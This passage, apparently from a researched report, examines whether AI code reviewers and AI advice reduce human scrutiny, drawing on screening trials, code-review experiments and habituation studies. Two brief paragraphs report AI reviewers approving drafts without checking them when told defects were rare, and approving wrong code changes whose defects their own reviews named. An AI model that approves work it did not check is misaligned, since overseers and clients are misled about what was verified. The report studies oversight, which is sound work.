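Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of these misses are hasty responses. After pressing "absent" hundreds of times, people press it again before they have finished thinking, and they can correct the mistake if the experimenter lets them. This probably explains some of the effect, but Kunar cites several later experiments in which people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones after the researchers had removed these errors.

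The effect also seems to occur among professionals doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancers, into a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

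The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, because the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. The radiologists also raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic, as we would expect if the rarity of cancer had made them more cautious about reporting it, though that difference could have been chance.

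An AI reviewer makes defects rarer in the work that people check after it. How much this matters depends on how common defects were to begin with. In the running example, an approval lowers the chance of a serious defect from 20 percent to 14 percent, which probably wouldn't change how anyone searches. But suppose a careful supplier has serious defects in only 5 percent of its deliveries, and the AI reviewer approves 19 percent of defective deliveries and 90 percent of sound ones. Only about 1 percent of the approved deliveries would then be defective, which is as rare as the rarest targets in the laboratory study. The engineer who gives the final sign-off would almost never find anything. Few defects would escape in total, but her sign-off would add less assurance than a client might think.

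Rarity may also explain part of the circuit-board result. The people working alone saw defects on about a quarter of the images. Those working with the robot went through 240 images without an unmarked defect before the five appeared. They could have been trying their best and still have missed more, as the radiologists did. The experiment can't separate this from loafing, and the two need different remedies. Reminding an engineer that she is responsible for the code might help with loafing, but would do little for someone who has stopped expecting to find anything.

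Kunar and colleagues trained volunteers to search for rare cancers with the help of computer marks. Correct marks helped, but when a cancer was present and the computer had marked nothing or marked the wrong place, people missed far more cancers than they did without computer marks. In code review, an AI's comments on two functions might similarly make a human reviewer more likely to miss a bug in a third function that the AI didn't comment on.

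### Better AI and less effort

If people ration their attention sensibly, they should check a better machine's work less. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* turns this idea into a model in which a better machine can lead to worse decisions.

In the model, a person can accept what the machine suggests, or pay a cost to investigate and be certain of the right answer. They investigate only when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds that cost. Suppose investigating costs one-tenth of what a correct decision is worth. If the machine is right 80 percent of the time, the person investigates every case and gets them all right. If the machine improves to 95 percent, investigating no longer pays, so the person accepts every suggestion and gets 5 percent of the cases wrong. (In the full model the machine is surer of some cases than of others, so the person investigates only the doubtful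 ones.)

The person in this example is behaving rationally, given what they stand to gain and lose. A client might prefer a different trade-off, because the engineer spends her own time on checking, while the wholesaler may bear the loss from an error. The model exaggerates the drop because it assumes that a person who makes the effort is never wrong.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75, 85 or more than 99 percent of the time, and were told how accurate it was. The table gives the estimates for the 32 applications that counted, not adjusted for the recruiters' experience.

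| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 |
| More than 99% accurate | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment's best-known finding, that recruiters did better with the weaker AI, is shaky. The gap between 75.4 and 74.4 percent could easily be chance, with a p-value of about 0.5. The group with the weaker AI also did better on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary for managers, calls the results "clear and striking" and mentions none of this.

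The result on effort is firmer, but it differs slightly from what the title suggests. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75 percent AI spent ten seconds longer. So the experiment is better evidence that people check more when they know a machine is unreliable than that they check less than usual when it is good. For a client, this suggests that a supplier's staff might check harder if they knew how often their AI reviewer missed things.

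Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using the 85 percent AI were right 74 percent of the time, so they would have done better to follow it every time. He also notes that the instructions gave different percentages for the two AIs but also described the better one as making "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so we can't tell whether the recruiters responded to the percentages or the wording. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

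His criticism applies less to defect review than to hiring. A recruiter who overrules a good recommendation replaces a right answer with a wrong one, whereas an engineer who looks for more defects after an AI review mostly adds to its findings, unless she dismisses a correct one.

AI reviewers can also follow the logic of the model quite closely. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer could look up the facts behind a draft, and nine lookups covered every line. In one experiment of 120 reviews, the prompt truthfully stated how common defects were. Average effort fell as defects became rarer, but in 96 percent of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. It switched between the two at a defect rate somewhere between 2 and 5 percent, near the point where checking stopped being worth its stated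 cost.

When the AI reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure 20 times out of 20. It missed errors because it didn't look, so in this experiment a log of its lookups would have been good evidence of whether it had reviewed the draft. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but it matters to a supplier who chains several AI reviewers together, because a later reviewer that learns defects are very rare may approve the work without checking anything.

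### Recent experiments on AI advice

Newer experiments use language models instead of robots and image software, and most of the participants have been physicians. These models are more like an AI reviewer in one respect, because they write their assessments in fluent prose.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, but incorrect advice left them less accurate than they had been without any. Experience seems to affect how much a machine's advice influences people. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians perform better but made no difference to specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased.

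The wholesaler's operations manager has even less knowledge with which to judge a machine's opinion than a junior physician does. It is reasonable to expect the client to be more easily swayed than the supplier's engineer, but these studies tested only professionals working in their own field.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines a situation closer to that of someone who receives finished work. In three user studies, people used a record of an AI agent's steps to check what it had done on a computer. They missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A clearer account of the work therefore doesn't guarantee that people will catch more errors.

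At least one trial in real clinics found no sign of people simply copying what a machine had written. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians had a chatbot's assessments of their patients and others did not. Copying should have made the first group's clinical notes look different, but a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about wholesale copying but less informative about complacency, because similar notes don't show whether the physicians would have noticed an error or omission by the chatbot.

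### Experts who discount the machine

Some experts have the opposite problem and give the machine too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions in some cases and extra information about the patient in others. The patient information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not, because the radiologists underweighted them.

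The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as statistically independent, although the two overlapped. A client who multiplies two miss rates makes the same error. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, a case should usually go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar pattern in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74 percent, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial did find a modest improvement with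 the same family of models, and the benefit may be larger when physicians are trained to use them.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that people defer to machines as a rule. If the senior engineer were like the radiologists, she would largely ignore the approval and read the code as carefully as she always had. She might still let defects through, but by dismissing a correct warning from the AI reviewer rather than by trusting its approval.

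The studies differ in what the machine's output allows people to skip, which may explain part of their disagreement. The radiologists in the experiment had to assess every case whatever the AI predicted. A busy person may take an approval to mean that a piece of work doesn't need their attention at all. Someone can distrust a machine's judgment on a question they are already studying and still welcome a reason not to open the file. This explanation is a guess, because nobody seems to have tested it directly.

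### What the breast-screening trials had

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic view comes from breast screening, where hospitals deliberately reduced human reading of scans and then counted the cancers they missed.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the high-risk examinations, and one read the rest. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 percent of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 percent reduction in reading work.

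*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, the nearest medical equivalent of escaped defects. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. That difference could be chance, but the trial aimed only to show that the AI procedure was no more than 20 percent worse, and the worst plausible result was 18 percent worse. Screening in the AI group also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, with no increase in false alarms.

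Other trials had similar results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two of them. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce the number of cancers found by more than a small margin. In a Korean study, single radiologists found 13.8 percent more cancers with AI support than without it. The review warns against averaging these trials because they compared different arrangements of radiologists and AI.

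This doesn't prove that the radiologists stayed as alert as before. MASAI measured the results of the whole procedure, so individual readers could have become less careful while the software more than made up for it, as the robot did in the circuit-board experiment. But patients and clients care about the result, so a client would have good reason to accept less human scrutiny of code if AI review had similar evidence behind it.

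An ordinary approval lacks most of what made the Swedish result trustworthy. In MASAI, the researchers decided in advance which examinations could have fewer readers, and at least one radiologist still read every image. In the wholesaler's case, the software firm's engineer decided on her own that day to cut her review of the returns code to two minutes, and no record of the decision exists.

Some screening trials also kept the AI's result from influencing the human readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's result when they read the images, so it could not make them complacent about a particular patient. The senior engineer, by contrast, saw the AI's approval before she saw the code.

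The software in these trials also did one narrow task on one kind of image, and the researchers could check its results against later diagnoses. "Ready to merge" covers everything from a misspelled label to a misunderstood returns policy, and there may never be a definitive answer to check it against. To find out whether AI approvals had made its work better or worse, a supplier would need a similar set of changes that people had reviewed in the old way. It would also need to keep counting defects long after delivery, since the fault in the wholesaler's case took eight months to appear. MASAI followed the women for two years.

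## How AI reviews change what code reviewers look at

The AI reviewer had commented twice on the returns code before the senior engineer opened it, and neither comment was about the financial year. Studies of code review provide some evidence on whether such comments draw developers' attention away from the rest of the code, but much less on the effect of an approval without comments.

### Starting from an AI's review

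Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Some were logic errors, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. Most were problems that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated passages or comments that no longer matched the code.

The researchers analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers, with 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, developers had no AI review. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. In the third, they started from a flawless review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatic. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

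| Average per review, unless noted | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Flawless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review | none supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept most of the issues ChatGPT raised. They give the share as 89 percent, but their table shows that developers kept an average of 7.1 of 8.8 issues per review, or 81 percent. The 89 percent may be an average of each reviewer's percentage.

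ChatGPT's review made the final reviews longer but didn't help developers find more of the planted issues. The estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, though the experiment was small and its data also fit an effect that halved or doubled those odds. Two developers who had not taken part rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. Planted issues averaged 2.2, additional issues that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and additional issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. Developers with ChatGPT's review therefore reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones.

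ChatGPT's reviews named 42 percent of the planted issues on average. If developers kept all of those, they had to find only 14 percent of the remaining issues to reach 50 percent. Developers working alone found half of all the planted issues. A client who multiplied the two miss rates, 58 and 50 percent, would have expected developers using the reviews to miss 29 percent of the issues, but they missed about 50 percent.

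Part of that drop, from 50 to 14 percent, probably occurred because the remaining issues were harder to find. But in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, difficulty alone lowered the rate only from 50 to 36 percent. Tufano and colleagues think ChatGPT's review biased the developers who read it. However, my figure of 14 percent combines an average with a median, and it would be too low if developers had deleted some of ChatGPT's correct findings. A better test would take only the issues ChatGPT missed and compare how often people found them with and without its review, as the circuit-board experiment did with the robot's misses.

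### Looking where the AI points

Developers commented on a similar number of lines per review whether they worked alone, started from ChatGPT's review or started from a flawless review. But those working alone commented on a wider range of lines, 484 in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review and 407 for those who started from the flawless one. In the Java version of the number converter, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had commented on, while three developers with ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

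If a supplier has two engineers review the same code and both read the AI's comments first, they may look in the same places and miss the same defects, so the second engineer finds fewer additional defects than the supplier expects.

A rough calculation suggests that the AI's comments changed where developers looked more than how much they looked. Those working alone reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted, so they noticed nearly six others. Those who started from the flawless review reported 9.6, and subtracting the four planted issues leaves almost the same number.

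Developers took about 15 minutes longer on average when given either kind of AI review, although the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 unreliable timings. Developers had to read the supplied comments and check them against the code. Confidence didn't differ significantly either. Developers who typically found half the planted issues were about as confident as those whose reviews listed nearly all of them.

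The finding about severe issues is probably out of date. The best agent Yang and colleagues tested identified 72 percent of bugs, so a developer who kept its findings and added nothing might now do better than one working alone. Developers' tendency to focus on the AI's comments may be more likely to last as tools improve, because it also appeared with the flawless review, which no current tool can match.

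### What later studies add

Developers are choosier when accepting a comment means changing the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6 percent of code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from human reviewers. Keeping a comment in a review takes the reviewer almost no effort, so the 2024 result isn't good evidence that developers defer to AI reviewers in general.

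Some developers prefer the arrangement that raised concerns in the 2024 experiment. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, gave ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar two versions of an AI assistant. One began with a summary and a list of possible concerns, and the other waited for questions. The researchers designed the second version partly because highlighted lines can make reviewers overlook other areas. Developers generally preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where they would find it hardest to notice what the AI had left out. The study did not measure how many defects they missed.

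An approval can also hide a defect that the AI reviewer found. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but wrong code changes. At high effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong changes, and its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. It may have treated the behavior in question as something the task didn't require. An engineer who read the comments would have had a good chance of catching those 16 defects, but the approvals alone gave no sign of them.

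### Growing used to AI-written code

A single session can't show how reviewers change as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for such changes in seven months of records from open-source projects in 2025. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, such as Devin and GitHub's Copilot. The study covers human reviews of AI-written code, not approvals by AI reviewers.

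Yu and colleagues sorted 11,429 reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The researchers also compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approval rose less on that measure, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Most of the difference between the two results comes from averaging over halves, since the first five tenths average 29 percent and the last five average 37. About 52 percent of reviewers became more likely to approve, 28 percent became less likely, and the rest stayed the same.

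The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That figure includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how closely reviewers inspect the code. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the whole pattern, with reviewers getting used to approving agents' code and inspecting it less.

### Did the code get better?

The obvious alternative explanation is that the agents improved. All four agents in the comparison received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve more code if it contains fewer problems.

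To find out whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7 percent versus 37.8 percent). By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 percentage points higher.

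This is decent evidence that reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. But it doesn't show whether they grew careless about agents' code or the code got better, because either would raise approval only for agents' changes. The comparison also tracks a pool of reviewers by calendar month, so it doesn't show whether individual reviewers became more lenient toward agents than toward people. Only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both the earlier and later periods to check that.

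Yu and colleagues give several reasons to favor habituation over better agents as the explanation for rising approval. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more because the changes had become easier to read, though the quality of the changes could still have improved. Approval also followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which would be surprising if better agents were the whole explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

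The main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, whereas people who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect as deeply as before. I don't find this convincing, because comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who studies good code for an hour may have nothing to write, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

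The reviewers may have improved too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites data on public projects showing that, for 40 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Over several months, such a developer might learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

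Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also found a trend that seems to contradict this. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen toward 14 percent, about the same as for human-written ones. Both findings could be right, because people might review agents' code more often but less carefully. Researchers would have to compare defects in the code that reviewers approved early and late to settle whether habituation is a problem, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality.

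### The missing experiment on verdicts

The 2024 experiment changed the AI review that developers started from, and the habituation study covered AI-written code. Neither shows what happens when a person has to check a change after seeing only that an AI approved it.

An eye-tracking experiment comes closer in design because it varied a label while keeping the code the same. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four Python files. Comments in some files said an AI tool had generated certain passages, but people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

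Participants spent longer looking at the labeled passages. They looked at one complex 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60 percent. But the length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues used to judge how closely people scan, did not change. They had planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't score whether participants found them. As in the circuit-board experiment, longer looking is weak evidence of a better check.

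This result doesn't contradict the habituation study, because a one-hour session with a fictional tool can't show how participants would treat its code after six months. The result also leaves open whether an AI's approval would make people more or less careful. Many participants said they distrusted code written by an AI, which is a reason for caution, but an AI's approval is supposed to be a reason for confidence.

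Recent research doesn't appear to include an experiment that varies only the AI reviewer's verdict. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Developers would review the same changes with the same planted bugs, but only some would see "ready to approve" at the top of the page, and researchers would count the bugs each group missed. The nearest equivalent to a bare approval is a ChatGPT review in the 2024 experiment, which reported no issues in a Python stopwatch program that contained four planted ones, but too few developers reviewed that program to support a conclusion. For now, the claim that an approval itself reduces scrutiny of code is based mainly on analogies with other kinds of inspection.

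### Too much code to review

Developers may also check less because they have too much to check, even if they don't trust the AI reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was writing about 90 percent of new pull requests. The number of new pull requests had grown 3.1 times from early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

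The company mostly closed the gap with AI review. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with such a comment fell from about 44 to 31 percent.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more code, which could happen even if none of them trusted the AI reviewer. A growing workload could have had the same effect on the reviewers in the habituation study.

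Other results from the company are more reassuring. Reviewers wrote about 9 percent more comments on AI-written pull requests than on others by the same developer in the same month. The share of changes that developers later reverted declined slightly, and the number of bug fixes soon after AI-written changes did not rise. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects.

Late in the period, the company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, having decided that nobody needed to look at them. Clients who receive these changes lose the human check because of that decision, rather than because reviewers became complacent.

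Practitioners describe similar pressure elsewhere. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used an AI model to sort the arguments in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, and built a theory of how the causes relate. They found the most common reaction to a heavier load was to review less deeply. Some practitioners also said AI-written code looks so polished that reviewers become less careful. These are opinions, often from enthusiasts and vendors, so they are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence of how often this happens.

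Adopting AI review doesn't seem to solve the problem of having too much code to review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't, and if anything slightly more, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection altogether. It concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, whereas a language model may approve the code without comment. Its main remedy is to require several agents to agree, but Litvak's test on scientific papers showed that eleven AI systems can all miss the same error.

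Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Before putting effort into reviewing AI-written code, respondents looked for a change with a limited scope, a reason for it, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. An AI approval doesn't provide a responsible person or explain why the client needs the change. Under pressure, though, reviewers may not apply the standards they describe in a survey.

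### Time for harder questions

The hope is that an AI reviewer will handle routine problems and leave people free to think about design and purpose. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 percent of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns, and 14 percent disagreed. Among those asked how AI had affected their reviews, 78 percent said the quality had improved and 4 percent said it had worsened.

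This division of work could have helped the wholesaler. With the blank customer records already handled, the senior engineer could have asked what the returns policy required and whether the code would still follow it in January.

But the plan depends on the AI reviewer catching the lower-level defects. In the same survey, 54 percent of respondents said that its comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent said they worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. The AI and human reviewers can also both miss the same defect. The wholesaler's fault was a small error in a date condition, but a reviewer had to know the purpose of the check to see that it was wrong. An engineer who discussed only the design might never have read that line.

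Reviewers who stop reading the details may also understand the code less well when they review the next change. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Their theory predicts that this loss of understanding makes later reviews worse, but nobody has tested that. Of the developers surveyed, 43 percent said code review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code, and 38 percent disagreed.

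The 2024 experiment was a small test of the hopeful view. Developers given the flawless review already had every planted issue in front of them, so they could have spent their time looking for others. They took at least as long as people working alone but found about the same number of additional issues. Larger projects might give a different result, because programs of a few hundred lines don't raise many design questions.

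## Why confidence can rise while the work gets worse

In the 2024 review experiment, AI reviews made no significant difference to developers' confidence. An earlier experiment at Stanford University suggested that AI help can make people more confident in their work while lowering its quality. Similar studies with newer models have since supported only part of that claim.

### The Stanford experiment

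In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, which first appeared in 2022, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people short programming problems that each offered a chance to make a security mistake. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students or professional programmers. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and knew that the problems were about security. The researchers excluded one of the six problems from the analysis because its wording was too vague.

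| Task | Secure answers, with assistant | Secure answers, without | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% | A cipher that is trivial to break |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | Unsafe random numbers |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | Following a link that leads out of the folder |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | Letting a user's text run as a database command |
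| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | Mishandling very large numbers |

Perry and colleagues consider the C task inconclusive. Some people solved an easier problem than the one assigned, for example by printing the number instead of returning it, so they had fewer chances to make a security mistake.

The other four gaps reflect more than hidden dangers, because answers that didn't run or that the graders couldn't classify also failed to count as secure. On the signing task, these made up 36 percent of the assisted answers and 14 percent of the others. A person whose code doesn't run at least knows that something is wrong. The database task gives a cleaner comparison, because the share of unusable answers was about the same in both groups. On that task, 36 percent of people with the assistant wrote code that an attacker could exploit, compared with 7 percent of people without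 it.

In a survey, participants rated how secure they thought each of their answers was. On all five tasks, the group with the assistant rated its answers higher on average. On the encryption task, people whose answers were insecure rated them 3.5 on average if they had used the assistant and 2.0 if they had not.

Within the assisted group, people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than people who wrote insecure ones. Knowledge of security may explain both the distrust and the secure answers, because people who know about security have better reasons to doubt an assistant and are better able to fix its code. Most of the secure answers (87 percent) differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

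### Code that passed its tests

One participant's signing function shows how a careful person can end up confident in insecure code. A digital signature lets a recipient check that a message came from whoever holds a certain private key. The method in this task, ECDSA, needs a new secret number k for every message. If d is the private key and z is a number computed from the message, the signature consists of a number r, which depends on k, and a number s:

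s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here n is a fixed public number, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. An attacker who sees the signature knows everything in this equation except k and d. If the attacker can also predict k, rearranging the equation gives the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

The attacker could then sign any message as the key's owner, so the code must choose k in a way that nobody can predict.

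The participant asked the assistant for a signing function and received one that didn't run because it lacked the line that loads a library. The participant used the error messages to identify the missing library, added it, wrote some tests, and submitted the function after it passed them. The graders found that it worked but was insecure. Under their grading scheme, working answers to this task that were less than secure had a poor source of random numbers.

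A recipient can verify a signature made with a predictable k just as easily as one made with a good k. A test that signs a message and checks the signature will therefore pass in both cases. A passed test, like an AI approval, lowers the odds of a defect only if defective code is less likely to pass than sound code. These tests gave the participant good reason to believe that the function would sign messages, but no reason to believe that its signatures were safe from forgery.

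Another participant was unsure about a detail of the key and wrote, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Testing later would have helped only if the participant had known what an attacker might try.

### How firm the result is

The study's pooled analysis doesn't quite support its abstract's claim that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. After combining the five tasks and adjusting for security training, student status and programming experience, Perry and colleagues estimated that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056). Their standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a 72 percent reduction in the odds to a 2 percent increase.

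Encryption gave the clearest result of any single task, with a p-value of 0.018. This missed the threshold for significance, which the researchers had set at 0.01 because running several tests makes a chance finding more likely. The p-values for the other tasks were well above that threshold.

Some of the confidence figures also depend on very few people. For the signing task, Perry and colleagues report that participants with secure answers gave the assistant an average trust score of 1.0, while those with insecure answers gave it 3.53. Only one of the 33 assisted participants signed securely, so the 1.0 is one person's score. The 2.0 for unassisted participants with insecure encryption answers comes from at most eight people, because six of the 14 in that group answered securely.

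*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), a slightly earlier study, found no clear harm. In it, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, some with help from a weaker OpenAI model. According to later summaries, the students with AI help produced more working code, and their rate of critical security bugs was at most 10 percent higher. This fits the Stanford result for C, the one task where the assistant didn't seem to hurt. The harm may depend on the language and the task, or it may be smaller than the Stanford percentages suggest.

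The Stanford model is also long obsolete. It often wrote JavaScript when people wanted C, and its mistakes are weak evidence of how a supplier's agent writes code today. The finding about confidence could still hold, because people with a better model also have to judge code they didn't write.

### Repeating the comparison with newer models

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large retest. The researchers hired 159 freelance developers to build the login and link-saving parts of a small web application, and asked all of them to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers then checked the 138 working programs for five common weaknesses, giving one point for each weakness avoided.

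The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version. Scores were slightly higher with AI, the opposite of the Stanford result, but the differences were not statistically significant. Developers with AI also rated the security of their own code slightly higher, at 5.41 and 5.48 compared with 5.23 without AI, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. All three groups thought their programs were fairly secure, although the average program had about three of the five weaknesses.

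In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers write two Java programs each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Copilot was running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One program had to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other had to read a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets users grant a program access without giving it their password.

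Twenty of the 22 developers with Copilot got the Gmail program working, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, who took an average of 62 minutes. But none of the programs assessed for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew that their code's security would count.

After each task, developers rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. Across both tasks, they agreed for 31 of the 44 programs written with Copilot and 31 of the 44 written without it. They admitted that a program was insecure in three cases with Copilot and eight without, but Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings.

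Developers still overrate the security of their code with or without AI help, but the newer studies don't show that AI widens this gap between confidence and quality. The Stanford result may have reflected a poor model, a small sample or both.

AI help could still increase the amount of insecure software that clients accept. Of the 22 Gmail programs that developers wrote without Copilot, 12 didn't fully work, and a client who tried them would probably have sent them back. With Copilot, only two didn't fully work. So a client would have received 20 insecure programs that seemed finished, rather than ten, even though Copilot had not made the typical program any less secure.

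### What current agents produce

These user studies tested models older than today's coding agents. Benchmarks give good figures on the code that current agents write, but they don't measure how confident users are in it.

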